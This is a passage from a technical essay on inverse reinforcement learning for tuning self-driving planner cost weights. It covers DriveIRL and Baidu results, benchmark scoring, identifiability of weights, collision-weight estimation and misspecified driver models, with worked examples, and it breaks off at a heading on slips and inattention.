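The sideways figures are almost identical, presumably because both networks controlled only the speed. The collision figures are identical, so the cases were probably too easy to separate the two cost functions, or other parts of the planner prevented the collisions. The only large difference is in how smoothly the car sped up and slowed down. This supports Baidu's way of training a cost function, but it can't show whether the result drives better than the hand-tuned cost function it was meant to replace.

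Between 2 April and 25 July 2018, Apollo also drove more than 25,000 miles on roads with the learned cost function. Fan and colleagues describe its performance as good, but they don't report how often a safety driver took over or how the earlier weights performed on similar roads. The mileage shows that Baidu trusted the new cost function enough to keep using it for almost four months.

### Against driving formulas: Motional's DriveIRL

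Phan-Minh and colleagues call their planner DriveIRL and describe it as the first planner based on IRL to drive a car in dense city traffic. The planner scores each candidate on six groups of features:

- the time until a collision with another road user
- the distance and speed of the vehicle ahead
- the largest jerk
- the largest sideways acceleration
- how smoothly the candidate continues the car's last second of movement
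- how the speed compares with the limit

Each group passes through its own small neural network, and another layer lets the groups influence one another. The planner then multiplies the six scores by learned weights and adds them up. The scorer has about 88,700 learned parameters, so an engineer who reads the six final weights sees only a small part of what the planner has learned.

The main test was closed-loop, meaning the planner drove on from wherever its own earlier plans had taken it. It covered 3,000 10-second scenes in which the other vehicles replayed their recorded movements. The two baselines were the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for following the car ahead, and a planner that kept a constant speed along the lane. The researchers also ran DriveIRL with and without a safety filter, a fixed check that removes unsafe candidates before scoring. In the table, higher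 is better for safety, comfort and progress, and lower is better in the other columns.

| Planner | Safety | Comfort | Progress | Distance from human | Collisions | Tailgating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveIRL with safety filter | 0.930 | 0.815 | 0.971 | 2.20 | 0.001 | 0.006 |
| DriveIRL without it | 0.916 | 0.830 | 0.986 | 2.35 | 0.003 | 0.017 |
| Car-following formula | 0.891 | 0.898 | 0.987 | 4.48 | 0.005 | 0.019 |
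| Constant speed | 0.669 | 0.992 | 0.902 | 3.96 | 0.161 | 0.166 |

The formula is a reasonable baseline, since DriveIRL mostly had to stay in its lane and follow traffic in this test. DriveIRL stayed much closer to the human's path, but the formula gave a more comfortable ride and made as much progress. If the collision column gives the share of scenes with a collision, DriveIRL without its filter collided in about 9 scenes and the formula in about 15, a difference that could be chance. With the filter, DriveIRL collided in about 3, clearly fewer than the formula, but the filter isn't learned and the researchers did not try it with the formula.

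The DriveIRL paper also reports smaller tests on 1,000 scenes, changing one part of the method at a time. The full version had a collision score of 0.001. The score rose to 0.055 without the time-to-collision feature and to 0.018 when the features could not influence one another. The second result suggests that a cost function that only adds up separate contributions can miss something important, although that version's network seems to have been simpler in other ways too. Removing the feature that links a candidate to the car's recent movement barely changed the collision score but lowered comfort from 0.840 to 0.697.

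The choice of demonstrations mattered almost as much as the most important feature. When the researchers allowed possibly unsafe candidates as demonstrations, the collision score rose from 0.001 to 0.036 and the tailgating score from 0.015 to 0.049. If a learned planner tailgates, it therefore makes sense to check the demonstrations before adding features.

Motional then tested DriveIRL on the Las Vegas Strip, a busy road, with a trained operator ready to take over. Without the safety filter, the car drove itself for 8.8 miles of an 11-mile route. The operator took over twice because of undesired behaviour, and otherwise only where the rules of the test required it, such as in construction zones. With the filter, the car drove itself for 6.9 of 8.5 miles, and the operator took over only where the rules required it.

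The distances are too short to show that the filter caused the improvement. If bad behaviour occurred on average twice in every 8.8 miles, the car would still drive 6.9 miles without any about a fifth of the time. The drives do show that a planner with a learned cost can handle real cut-ins and heavy traffic for several miles, which none of the simulations could establish. Motional did not drive the same route with a hand-tuned planner, so the drives can't show whether the learned cost is better.

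### Automatic tuning without inverse reinforcement learning

An engineer can automate tuning without assuming anything about how people choose. A program changes the weights, runs the planner in simulation, scores the result and tries again. This requires only a score, and if the score measures how far the result is from a recording of human driving, the method does much the same job as IRL.

In *Automatic Parameter Tuning of Self-Driving Vehicles*, Wu, Nenchev and Rathgeber (2024) tuned five weights of a planner that steers along a lane to match a human drive. They used one recording from BMW's test track, in which the driver took a right-hand bend at about 90 km/h and then a tight left-hand bend at about 60 km/h. Starting from manually tuned weights, three optimisation methods reduced the total squared difference between the simulated drive and the recording from 34.9 to between 28.2 and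 32.0, an improvement of 8% to 19%.

These figures resemble Volkswagen's gains over an expert, and BMW needed far less data. The simulated car also continued from its own position, so a steady drift would have raised the total. But the BMW team tested the weights on the same recording they had used for tuning, so the improvement may not carry over to another road. The three methods also produced quite different weights, with the weight on sideways position ranging from 2.4 to 18 times the weight on heading.

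The score was also a problem because it added squared errors in position, heading and curvature without rescaling them, and position accounted for nearly all of the total. The two methods with the lowest totals matched the driver's position better than the third method did, but they matched the curvature of the driver's path worse, by 23% and 31%. Passengers feel curvature as a sideways force, so they might have preferred the third method.

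The score used to tune weights doesn't have to involve human driving. *TurboMPC* (2026) describes control software that tuned its own weights for a simulated racing car in a search of more than 256 trials. The car became faster and more aggressive, as expected from a score that rewards speed. A score for a road car would also have to cover comfort, caution and consideration for others, and deciding how much each should count is the same problem that makes hand tuning difficult. The strongest argument for IRL is that it learns those trade-offs from people's driving.

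For many researchers, a public benchmark now supplies the score. nuPlan, a collection of recorded drives that includes Motional's Las Vegas data, has a closed-loop score that combines penalties for serious faults with a weighted average of other measures. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) tunes the cost weights and safety margins of conventional planners by random search, using only 84 training scenes and the official score. A rule-based planner called PDM-Closed likewise ranks its candidates by a measure similar to the benchmark's own. The 2026 paper lists these scores for it and for Diffusion Planner, a neural planner trained by imitation:

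| Test scenes | Other traffic | PDM-Closed | Diffusion Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Replays its recording | 92.8 | 89.9 |
| Standard | Reacts to the car | 92.1 | 82.8 |
| Hard | Replays its recording | 65.1 | 76.0 |
| Hard | Reacts to the car | 75.2 | 69.2 |

The rule-based planner scores higher in three of the four comparisons but almost 11 points lower in the other. *CaRL* (2025) also found that rule-based and hybrid planners beat every imitation-based planner in its comparison. Its own planner, which learned by trial and error from a simple reward, scored 93.87 with replayed traffic and 93.12 with reactive traffic. The 2026 paper lists the same planner at 91.3 and 90.6, so differences of two points between papers don't mean much. None of these planners learned its weights by IRL, so the scores don't show whether IRL or direct search gives better weights, but they do show that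 imitating people more closely doesn't always produce a higher driving score.

People can also tune a planner by correcting the car. A correction can be easier to give than a demonstration, because it only has to indicate which way the trajectory should change. *Interpreting and Improving Optimal Control Problems with Directional Corrections* (2025) used corrections to tune a planner that followed another car. The planner learned to hold the desired gap to within 0.15 metres, although its long-term prediction of the other car was wrong. In that test, it received a correction whenever the gap was off by more than 0.1 metres, which is far more precise and consistent feedback than a passenger would give.

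Passengers might also tune the weights by saying what they want. *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (Martinez-Baselga, Mustafa and Alonso-Mora, 2026) uses a language model to turn requests such as "I'm feeling dizzy" into six cost weights and a target speed. The passenger approves a plain description of the change before the car adopts it. In a simulated merge, requests for speed generally made the car a little faster. But after "Be conservative", the car's average acceleration was 0.28 m/s², the same as after a request to hurry and higher than the 0.22 m/s² after a request to drive normally. This happened even though the language model had correctly raised the cost weight on acceleration.

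Martinez-Baselga and colleagues also found that weights suited to a clear road caused a simulated collision when the car used them before it had finished merging. They did not compare their method with learned weights. The method might work best for adjusting learned weights, since a passenger can easily ask for gentler driving but can't specify a whole driving style.

### When closeness to the human is both target and yardstick

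Most of the successes described here were measured by how closely the planner matched human trajectories, which is also what it was tuned to do. This measure suits a model that predicts what drivers will do. It is nearly circular as a test of driving quality, because weights tuned for human-likeness will usually score better on it than weights tuned for something else. Testing on new recordings is more rigorous, but it only shows that the likeness carries over to other scenes.

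DriveIRL's results show how poor a guide the distance can be. The constant-speed planner stayed closer to the human path than the car-following formula did, although it collided about 32 times as often. Versions of DriveIRL itself show the same problem:

| Version of DriveIRL | Distance from human | Collisions | Tailgating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full version | 2.29 | 0.001 | 0.015 |
| Trained without random changes to the starting position and speed | 2.29 | 0.005 | 0.055 |
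| Trained with more copies of rare scenes | 2.21 | 0.005 | 0.022 |
| Without the jerk feature | 2.20 | 0.001 | 0.029 |

An engineer who looked only at distance would choose the last version, which tailgated about twice as much as the full one. With 1,000 scenes, a collision score of 0.005 may mean only five collisions, so the differences in collision scores could be chance. The rise in tailgating from 0.015 to 0.055 is too large to dismiss, yet the distance did not change.

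The average distance from the human trajectory treats harmless and dangerous differences alike. Suppose a driver stops four metres behind a stationary van. A planner that stops three metres further back and one that stops three metres closer are equally far from the human trajectory, but the second leaves a gap of only one metre. Averaging also dilutes brief mistakes. A car that matches the human for nine seconds and hits something in the tenth can still have a small average distance.

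Judging a planner only by how closely it matches human driving also penalises it for doing better than people. Morales and Ferreri had asked their pairs of drivers to stay side by side while talking. In a simulated clear corridor, the fitted planner kept the vehicles in a good position for conversation 81% of the time in one direction and 92% in the other, compared with 53% and 56% for the people. Among obstacles, it did so 61% and 69% of the time, compared with 34% and 36%. The planner's driving was less varied than the people's, and no vehicle hit a wall or an obstacle in 48 runs.

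Other measures may also depend on human driving. Phan-Minh and colleagues set the limits for their safety and comfort scores by examining expert driving, then adjusted them after experience on the Strip. This is a reasonable way to find out what passengers will accept, but it makes the human driver's perfect safety score less informative. Baidu's study has a weak baseline, but its fixed limits on acceleration and jerk are a strength because they avoid direct comparison with a human trajectory.

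Benchmark scores don't remove the circularity, because researchers have begun to train on them too. *Designing Versatile Samples for Learned Trajectory Scoring* (2026) trains a separate network to predict each of the nine terms in a benchmark's score, then selects the candidate with the best predicted total. *Mosaic* (2026) instead uses a scoring rule modelled on nuPlan's, with fixed weights that include 5 for progress and 2 for comfort. *CLOVER* (2026) warns that a planner that only maximises an imperfect learned score can exploit the scorer's mistakes. A benchmark score can also leave out something passengers care about, even if it is predicted perfectly.

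*Old-School Planners* shows how the choice of measure can affect the weights. It tunes for nuPlan using the closed-loop driving score, but for nuScenes using the distance from the human path plus the collision rate. The same planner can get different weights for the two benchmarks, and each set may be best by its own measure. A company could learn more by driving the same routes with its hand-tuned and learned weights, without telling the passengers which is which, and comparing the passengers' ratings and the number of takeovers. If the learned weights did no better, they might still be worth using for the engineering time they saved, but the company would need records of that time to judge.

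## When the data cannot settle a weight

The BMW team that tuned five planner weights with three optimisation methods got similar scores from very different weights. IRL often has the same problem. A weight is identifiable if the data can single out one value for it. In a typical planner only some weights are identifiable, but the fitting program outputs a number for every weight, and you can't tell from the numbers which weights are identifiable.

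### Why several sets of weights fit equally well

Recording more driving doesn't always settle a weight. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that several reward functions often fit even infinite data equally well. Skalse and Abate (2024) work out exactly which reward functions remain possible when people choose as maximum-entropy IRL assumes, in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Even someone who knew how often a person takes each action in every situation could not rule out two kinds of change to the reward.

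One kind, called potential shaping, adds rewards that cancel out over time. Suppose a car gains 5 points for moving into the left lane and loses 5 for moving back. Over any drive that starts and ends in the right lane, the points add up to zero, so they don't affect which drive is best. With discounting, the amounts have to be adjusted to cancel. The other kind moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average reward. Suppose one overtaking manoeuvre in 100 ends in a near miss. A cost of 1 for every manoeuvre has the same average as a cost of 100 for each near miss, so drivers with either cost would overtake equally often.

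For a planner that ranks a list of candidates, the condition is simpler. The probabilities in maximum-entropy IRL depend only on cost differences within a scene. Two sets of weights, w and w′, therefore fit equally well if, in every scene,

(w′ − w)·fᵢ is the same for every candidate i

A feature that has the same value for every candidate in a scene meets this condition whatever its weight. Suppose an engineer adds a feature that is 1 on a wet road and 0 on a dry one. It varies between scenes, but within a scene it adds the same cost to every candidate, so it cancels out. To learn whether people leave more room in the rain, the engineer would have to use a feature that multiplies wetness by closeness.

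When the data cannot settle a feature's weight, its value depends on the fitting procedure. Without a penalty on large weights, the weight keeps its starting value, which is often random. With a penalty, it shrinks towards zero, but this can be slow. With a learning rate of 0.05 and a penalty strength λ of 0.01, the weight still has 82% of its starting value after 200 plain gradient updates.

A physical limit can also hide a preference. The vehicles in Morales and Ferreri's study could not go faster than 1.24 metres per second, and the drivers' speeds bunched at that limit, so the recordings can't show how fast they would have liked to go. Fitting the preferred speed on straight stretches to the drivers' median speeds gave only 1.09 metres per second, so the researchers set it to the limit instead.

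IRL, like hand tuning, has trouble with features that rise and fall together. Suppose that in every recorded scene, a candidate's braking value is exactly twice its closeness value. A closeness weight of 3 and a braking weight of 0 then give every candidate the same cost as weights of 1 and 1. Suppose the car then approaches a red light with nobody ahead, so closeness is 0. It can brake late (braking 2), or brake early (braking 0.5) and lose a second. With a delay weight of 1, late braking has the lower cost under the first pair of weights (0 versus 1), but early braking has the lower cost under the second (1.5 versus 2).

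The penalty on large weights breaks such a tie. A small penalty on the squares of the weights would give 0.6 for closeness and 1.2 for braking, while one on their absolute sizes would give 0 and 1.5. Both results come from the form of the penalty and the units of the features. If the two features move together closely but not exactly, enough data will separate their effects, but the weights may vary a lot until then.

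The data also don't determine the overall scale of the weights, because it depends on how consistently the method assumes people choose. Skalse and Abate prove that a wrong assumption about consistency only rescales the learned reward, so it doesn't change which behaviour ranks highest.

The scale of learned weights matters when an engineer combines them with a weight set by hand. Suppose the fitted delay weight is 1.71, as in the three-gap example, and the engineer sets the collision weight to 10. The planner then penalizes a collision as much as 5.8 seconds of delay. If drivers with the same preferences chose twice as consistently, the fitted delay weight would be 3.42, and the planner would penalize a collision only as much as 2.9 seconds of delay.

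### The price of a collision

Recordings of ordinary driving contain almost no crashes. If the candidates contain none either, the collision feature never varies and the fit can't determine its weight. Adding candidates that collide makes the feature vary. But if every recorded driver avoided colliding, the likelihood keeps rising as the collision weight grows, just as it would in the three-gap scene if every driver took the middle gap, so the best-fitting weight is infinite unless something else limits it.

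Suppose there are 1,000 scenes, each with one safe candidate and one that collides, identical in every other feature. The human always takes the safe one. If the collision feature is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, a collision weight of w gives the safe candidate a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−w)). With a penalty of λ times the squared weight, the fit maximises

−1,000 ln(1 + exp(−w)) − λw²

The maximum is where the upward pull of the data equals the downward pull of the penalty:

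1,000 / (1 + exp(w)) = 2λw

The table gives the solutions for four values of λ. The last column divides the collision weight by a delay weight held at 1.71.

| λ | Collision weight | Predicted share of drivers who collide | Delay that costs as much as a certain collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7 | 0.9% | 2.7 seconds |
| 0.1 | 6.6 | 0.1% | 3.9 seconds |
| 0.01 | 8.7 | 0.02% | 5.1 seconds |
| 0.001 | 10.7 | 0.002% | 6.3 seconds |

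All four weights fit the recordings almost perfectly, but they all imply absurd trade-offs between collision risk and time. If a planner multiplies the collision weight by the probability of a collision, it would accept a 37% chance of crashing to save one second with the weight from the first row, and a 26% chance with the weight from the second.

A larger dataset barely improves the result. With a million such scenes and a λ of 1, the weight is 10.7, the same as with 1,000 scenes and a λ of 0.001. If the penalty applies to the average log-likelihood, as in Morales and Ferreri's study, the number of scenes makes no difference at all. Their λ of 0.001 would give a collision weight of 4.7 in this example, however many scenes there were. (Their planner has no collision weight and relies on fixed rules instead.)

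Removing the penalty only makes the weight depend on when training stops. Starting from zero, with gradient steps of size 1 on the average log-likelihood, the weight would be about 4.6 after 100 steps and 6.9 after 1,000.

In their highway study, Huang and colleagues avoided the problem by fixing the collision weight at −10 in their reward function, which is equivalent to a cost weight of 10. This makes a candidate with the highest collision value about 22,000 times less probable than an otherwise equal safe one. The penalty may explain why fixing the weight worked better than learning it. With 35 scenes like those in the example and the study's λ of 0.01, the fitted weight would be about 5.7, which leaves more probability on candidates that nobody would choose.

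A collision weight of 10 may be large enough for predicting drivers, but that doesn't make it a sensible penalty for a crash. Its relative effect also varies between drivers, because the researchers fitted the other weights separately for each person. A more consistent driver would tend to get larger weights on speed and comfort, so the fixed collision weight would count for relatively less.

In the later city study, Huang and colleagues learned the collision weight along with the others. Their safety feature counts the tenths of a second in which the car overlaps another road user, averaged over several predicted futures according to their probabilities. A one-second overlap therefore adds ten times the weight to the cost. If the prediction of the other cars is wrong, this feature can be nonzero even for the candidate closest to the human's trajectory. Such cases would keep the weight finite,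 but its size would partly reflect prediction errors.

The length of training may have limited that weight too. The researchers used the optimiser Adam, which typically changes a weight by no more than about the learning rate per update. Their learning rate started at 0.01 and fell by 10% every 50 updates, so over the 500 updates a weight could move only about 3.3 from its starting value. Their tests measured closeness to human trajectories, so a larger collision weight would barely change the results once the colliding candidates were ranked last.

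Recordings contain better evidence about smaller risks. Drivers accept a shorter gap to save time on some occasions and refuse it on others, which helps set both an upper and a lower limit on the weight for closeness. In principle, an engineer could estimate the crash risk at each gap and use it to derive a weight for crashes. If drivers accepted an extra one-in-a-million chance of a crash to save a second, a crash would weigh as much as a million seconds of delay, or about 12 days. This relies on drivers judging tiny risks correctly, which is doubtful, but the result shows how far a crash weight of three or four seconds could be from the trade-off drivers accept.

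### Signs of an unsettled weight

The engineer can check whether the data settle a weight by fitting the weights several times with different random starting values, demonstrations or penalties. If a weight changes a lot while the fit to new driving stays about the same, the data haven't settled it. The engineer should compare ratios between weights, since a stronger penalty usually shrinks them all. In the three-gap example, adding a penalty cut both weights by about 30%, but the ratio of closeness to delay fell only from 1.74 to 1.67. In the collision example, reducing λ from 1 to 0.1 raised the ratio of collision to delay by 42%, while the probability of the humans' choices rose only from 99.1% to 99.9%.

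Runs from different starting values can agree even when the data do not settle the weights. If the cost is a weighted sum and the fit penalizes squared weights, there is a single best answer, and every run will reach it if training lasts long enough. Without the penalty, if two features are tied, gradient steps change only the combination of their weights that affects the fit, and the rest of each weight stays where it started. The runs may therefore still look alike if they all start close together. In the highway study, Huang and colleagues drew the starting weights from a narrow distribution around zero. An engineer who wants to detect ties this way should switch off the penalty and start from widely different weights.

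Refitting the weights with part of the data left out shows whether a weight depends on a few people or places. In Morales and Ferreri's ten refits, the choices of the omitted pair ranked between 0.848 and 0.934, where 1 is the top rank and 0.5 is chance. But two sets of weights can predict equally well and still differ, so finding out whether a weight is stable requires comparing its values across the ten refits.

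An engineer can also look for ties without refitting. For each scene, the program computes the covariance matrix of the features across the candidates, weighting each candidate by its predicted probability. The sum of these matrices over all scenes gives the curvature of the log-likelihood. If the curvature is close to zero in some direction, the data don't determine that combination of weights. In the braking example, that direction is raising the closeness weight by 2 for every 1 the braking weight is lowered.

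For rare events, an engineer can tell whether the data settle a weight by counting the scenes in which the feature differs between candidates and, among those, the scenes in which the human accepted a higher value than some alternative offered. If the feature never differs, the weight is arbitrary. If it differs but the human never accepted a higher value, the penalty or the length of training probably determines the weight's size.

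### When the ambiguity matters

Skalse and Abate show that the ambiguity is harmless if people choose as the method assumes and the learned reward is used in the environment where it was learned. All the rewards that fit perfectly then rank every way of behaving in the same order. A planner can therefore split the weight between closeness and braking in any proportion, as long as the two features keep rising and falling together.

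The weights are less ambiguous when drivers choose inconsistently. In the three-gap scene, the drivers' 20, 70 and 10 split determined both weights, but if every driver had taken the middle gap, the closeness weight could be anywhere between one and four times the delay weight. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that perfect behaviour reveals the best option but usually not how the others rank.

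Whether a range of one to four is good enough depends on the scene the car faces next. In the earlier example of the badly parked van, the car could squeeze past (delay 0, closeness 2) or wait behind (delay 6, closeness 0.5). With the delay weight at 1, passing has the lower cost for any closeness weight below 4, so the car passes across the whole range. If the wait were only three seconds, the car would pass with a closeness weight below 2 and wait with one above 2, and the recordings of the three gaps don't show which side of 2 the weight is on.

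Two costs that are indistinguishable on one road can differ on another. In the overtaking example, a cost of 1 per manoeuvre and a cost of 100 per near miss were indistinguishable when one manoeuvre in 100 ended in a near miss. On a road where one in ten does, the first cost still averages 1 per manoeuvre, but the second averages 10. If drivers cared about the near misses, a planner using the first cost would overtake far too often on that road.

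Skalse and Abate prove that no amount of data from the old environment can rule out this kind of failure. They measure how differently two rewards rank behaviour in the new environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. Some rewards that fit the old data differ by the full 1, even if the environments differ only slightly and in a single situation. The same happens if the learner discounts future rewards differently from the driver.

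This is a worst case, because the theorems allow any reward for any change of situation. A planner with a dozen weights can express far fewer rewards, and many of those in the proof can't be written with its features. The result is a good reason to test on the new road, but it doesn't mean the weights will fail there.

Replacing the planner can make the learned reward work badly even on the same road. Suppose the reward includes the 5 points for entering the left lane and the loss of 5 for leaving it. These cancel over a whole drive, but a planner that looks only five seconds ahead may count the gain without the later loss and change lanes for no reason. A new candidate generator can also cause errors if the old one never proposed a collision, because the collision weight may then be zero and the new planner would give collisions no penalty.

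### Narrowing the range, or choosing within it

The best remedy is to record scenes in which the competing weights lead to different choices. Watching drivers at a van that would delay them by three seconds would show whether the closeness weight is above or below twice the delay weight. Scenes at red lights with no car ahead would separate the braking weight from the closeness weight. An engineer can look for such scenes in existing recordings before sending out a car. According to Skalse and Abate, earlier theoretical work found that combining data from several environments reduces the ambiguity. This remedy doesn't help with the collision weight, because nobody can collect demonstrations of people choosing to crash.

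If two features can't be separated, the engineer can merge them or drop one. Morales and Ferreri gave zero weight to the distance by which one vehicle was ahead of the other. This lost nothing, because the separation and the angle between the vehicles already determined that distance. If the engineer merged closeness and braking, the planner could no longer treat hard braking at an empty red light differently from close following. But the engineer would at least know about this limitation, instead of relying on a split between the two weights that was set by the penalty.

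The engineer can also keep every set of weights that predicts new driving nearly as well as the best one, and run the planner with each. The ambiguity matters only in scenes where these runs choose different candidates. Those scenes are good ones to record next, and until then the planner could take the more cautious candidate. Running every set takes little extra computation, because the features are the same for all of them. But a range produced by several penalties can still exclude the true weight, as in the collision table, where every weight is far too low.

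A planner usually needs a single set of weights. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, study how to choose one reward from the feasible set, which is all the rewards that explain the behaviour. Many existing methods take any reward in the set, which works well only if that reward is close to the true one. A worst-case method chooses the behaviour with the smallest possible loss under the least favourable reward in the set, but this can be too conservative and hard to compute. Lazzati and Metelli prefer to average the rewards in the set.

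Minimising the average loss over the feasible set is the same as planning with the set's average reward, or centroid, because the value of a plan is a weighted sum of its rewards. A planner's cost function is also a weighted sum, so averaging a candidate's cost over 50 sets of weights gives the same answer as calculating it once with the average weights.

The average depends on how the engineer limits the feasible set. A limit is needed because multiplying a reward by any positive number leaves the best behaviour unchanged, so the set has no outer limit of its own. In the three-gap example, with the delay weight fixed at 1, the closeness weight is between 1 and 4 and averages 2.5. With the closeness weight fixed at 1 instead, the delay weight is between 0.25 and 1 and averages 0.625, which makes closeness 1.6 times as important as delay. At the van with the three-second wait, the car waits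 under the first average and passes under the second.

Lazzati and Metelli prove that the common choice of giving equal weight to all rewards between −1 and 1 has a similar bias, because it makes some behaviours more likely than others before anyone has seen any data. They instead limit how much a situation can be worth and how much worse one action can be than the best, which treats all behaviours equally. The centroid then has a simple formula. If the driver always acts optimally, it gives a reward of 1 to each action the driver took and 0 to every other action in the same situation. Under the maximum-entropy assumption, it gives each action a reward equal to the logarithm of the probability that the driver takes it.

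In small grid worlds, plans made with these centroids mostly repeated the demonstrated actions wherever possible, even after the researchers reversed the effect of the direction commands. This is a reasonable default when nothing else is known, but it is close to copying the driver, so it loses much of IRL's appeal for driving. The method also works only for problems with a limited number of situations and actions, and Lazzati and Metelli leave larger or continuous problems to future work.

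The centroid also doesn't determine the penalty for a collision. The formula for perfect drivers gives a reward of 0 both to swerving into a wall and to braking slightly harder than the driver did. Under the maximum-entropy formula, an action that no driver took would have a reward of minus infinity, so the program replaces very small probabilities with a minimum that the engineer chooses. The action's reward is then −6.9 if the minimum is 0.001 and −9.2 if it is 0.0001.

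## When the model of the driver is wrong

Even when the data determine a weight precisely, it can be wrong, because IRL infers costs from choices and must assume how costs lead to choices. If people don't follow the exponential choice rule, or their real costs aren't a weighted sum of the given features, maximum-entropy IRL is misspecified. Data from more drivers then makes the weights more precise but brings them no closer to what the drivers want.

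### A fit that rewards closeness

Suppose 60% of drivers in the three-gap scene take the close gap, 30% the middle one and 10% the far one. They take the middle gap half as often as the close one and three times as often as the far one, which gives two equations:

closeness weight − delay weight = ln 0.5 ≈ −0.693

2 × delay weight − 0.5 × closeness weight = ln 3 ≈ 1.099

The solution has weights of about 0.50 for delay and −0.19 for closeness. These weights reproduce the drivers' choices exactly, but the negative sign makes closeness a benefit.

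With only the three gaps to choose from, the planner takes the close one, as most of the drivers did. Suppose the generator adds a candidate that nobody in the recordings drove. This candidate halves the distance to the car ahead, so closeness is 4, and gains half a second, so delay is −0.5. Its cost is about −1.02, compared with −0.38 for the close gap, so the planner takes it.

Forbidding negative weights wouldn't help. The best-fit weights would then be 0.61 for delay and 0 for closeness. They would predict shares of 59%, 32% and 9%, which look fine, but the planner would still choose the new candidate, with a cost of −0.31 against 0.

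The drivers may have disliked closeness all along. If twice as many drivers take the close gap as the middle one, a closeness weight of zero or more means that at most a quarter as many take the far gap as the middle one. Here a third as many do, so the model can fit the data only with a negative weight. The table shows four groups of drivers that would each produce the same 60, 30 and 10% split.

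| What the drivers were really like | Real delay weight | Real closeness weight |
|---|---|---|
| Half were looking at their phones and drifted into the close gap, and the rest chose 20%, 60% and 20% | 1.10 | 2.20 |
| Nine in every 100 took the far gap because of a pedestrian who is missing from the recording | 2.04 | 1.34 |
| Three-quarters were in a hurry and a quarter were not | 2.10 or 0.31 | 1.06 |
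| The first second of delay cost them 1.69, and each of the next two cost 0.80 | Not constant | 1.00 |
| What the fit returns in every case | 0.50 | −0.19 |

### Which wrong assumptions are harmless

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) work out which errors in the assumed choice rule do no harm. They suppose that a person uses one rule to turn a true reward into behaviour, while the learning method assumes another. The method is given the exact frequency with which the person takes each action in each situation, and it returns a reward that would produce this behaviour under the assumed rule. Any error in that reward therefore can't come from a shortage of data. The theorems cover problems with a finite number of situations and actions.

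Skalse and Abate judge the learned reward by two standards. The weaker one requires it to have the same best behaviour as the true reward, and the stronger one requires it to rank all possible behaviour in the same order.

| Assumed rule | Errors that leave the best behaviour unchanged | Errors that leave the whole ranking unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| People always act optimally | None | None, and even the correct rule doesn't reveal the ranking |
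| Boltzmann rationality: an action's probability rises exponentially with its value | Any real rule that gives every action some chance and the best actions the highest chance | A wrong level of consistency |
| Maximum causal entropy, the step-by-step form of maximum-entropy IRL | Some, but they have no simple description | A wrong level of consistency |

For a planner that chooses once from a list of candidates, the last two rules are the same. If the engineer only needs the best candidate, assuming Boltzmann rationality can work even when the model of the driver is quite wrong. In the example with the curved delay cost, the close gap is the best of the three for those drivers, and the fitted weights rank it first.

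Drivers on their phones violate the condition, because the middle gap is best for them but most of them end up in the close gap. The guarantee also applies only to the situations and actions in the data, so it doesn't cover the new candidate.

### Why a small error can have a large effect

The 2023 paper also shows that a wrong discount factor, or a wrong model of how the world responds to actions, removes the guarantee. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that an error in either, however small, can leave the learned reward about 0.5 from the true one on the paper's scale from 0 to 1, roughly the distance between two unrelated rewards. Skalse and Abate had presumed in 2023 that a slight error would still produce a reward similar to the true one.

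This can happen with the discount factor. Suppose a driver gains 890 points for entering the left lane and loses 1,000 points one step later. If the driver values the next step at 0.89 of the present one, the two amounts cancel and do not affect the driving. An engineer who assumes 0.90 would value the later loss at 900, so the two amounts would make entering the lane 10 points worse. The recordings look the same with or without these amounts, so no method can get the reward right in both cases. Scaling up both amounts can make the discrepancy arbitrarily large.

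A wrong model of the car's response can cause a similar error. Suppose that on a slippery surface, steering right sends the car straight right or along one of two diagonals, and all three outcomes are equally likely. One reward gives 1 point for each outcome. Another gives −1 for going straight right and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1 point, so they produce the same driving on that surface. On a surface with grip, where steering right sends the car straight right, it earns 1 point under the first reward and loses 1 under the second.

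Small errors in the observed behaviour can be just as damaging. If two candidates differ only by one second of delay, drivers with a delay weight of 0.01 take the quicker one 50.25% of the time, and drivers with a weight of −0.01 take it 49.75% of the time. An error of half a percentage point can therefore make people who dislike delay appear to like it. Skalse and Abate prove that if choices change smoothly with the reward, an arbitrarily small change in behaviour can almost completely reverse the inferred ranking. Ruling out tiny rewards doesn't prevent this, because a large reward can consist almost entirely of parts that never affect a choice.

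### Whether a few sensible features reduce the danger

These are worst-case results, and many of the rewards in the proofs can't be written with a planner's features. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of the bad cases, but add that the true reward must be among those that remain.

That condition matters most for driving. A planner whose only features are delay and closeness can't represent a delay cost that levels off. In the example, fitting a straight line to such a cost produced a negative closeness weight. Keeping the feature list short therefore protects against absurd rewards but risks excluding the real one.

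Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They too prove that a small error about people can ruin the inferred reward, but their proof needs a person whose odd behaviour falls on exactly the recorded actions. Under milder assumptions they obtain a limit:

average squared error in the weights ≤ (2/c) × average error in the choice probabilities

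The error in the choice probabilities is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The constant c measures how sharply the logarithm of a choice's probability curves as the weights change. Halving the modelling error halves the limit, so better models of drivers should give better weights. But when the data hardly constrain some combination of weights, c is close to zero and the limit allows almost any error in the weights.

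Hong and colleagues tested their result on simulated people who underestimated randomness or cared too much about the near future, and on demonstrations from ten people playing a spacecraft landing game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. In every test, the error in the reward shrank steadily as the model of the person improved. But each test inferred only one number, such as the position of the landing pad, so none could show whether an error in how the method treats delay would distort the weight on closeness.

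Skalse and Abate object that the distance between two sets of weights is a poor measure of how differently they make a planner behave, as the delay weights of 0.01 and −0.01 show. They also point out that Hong and colleagues assume a single best-fitting reward and don't establish when the curvature condition holds. Whichever side is right, the errors in the table of four groups don't depend on the strange rewards in the worst-case proofs.

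### Slips and inattention

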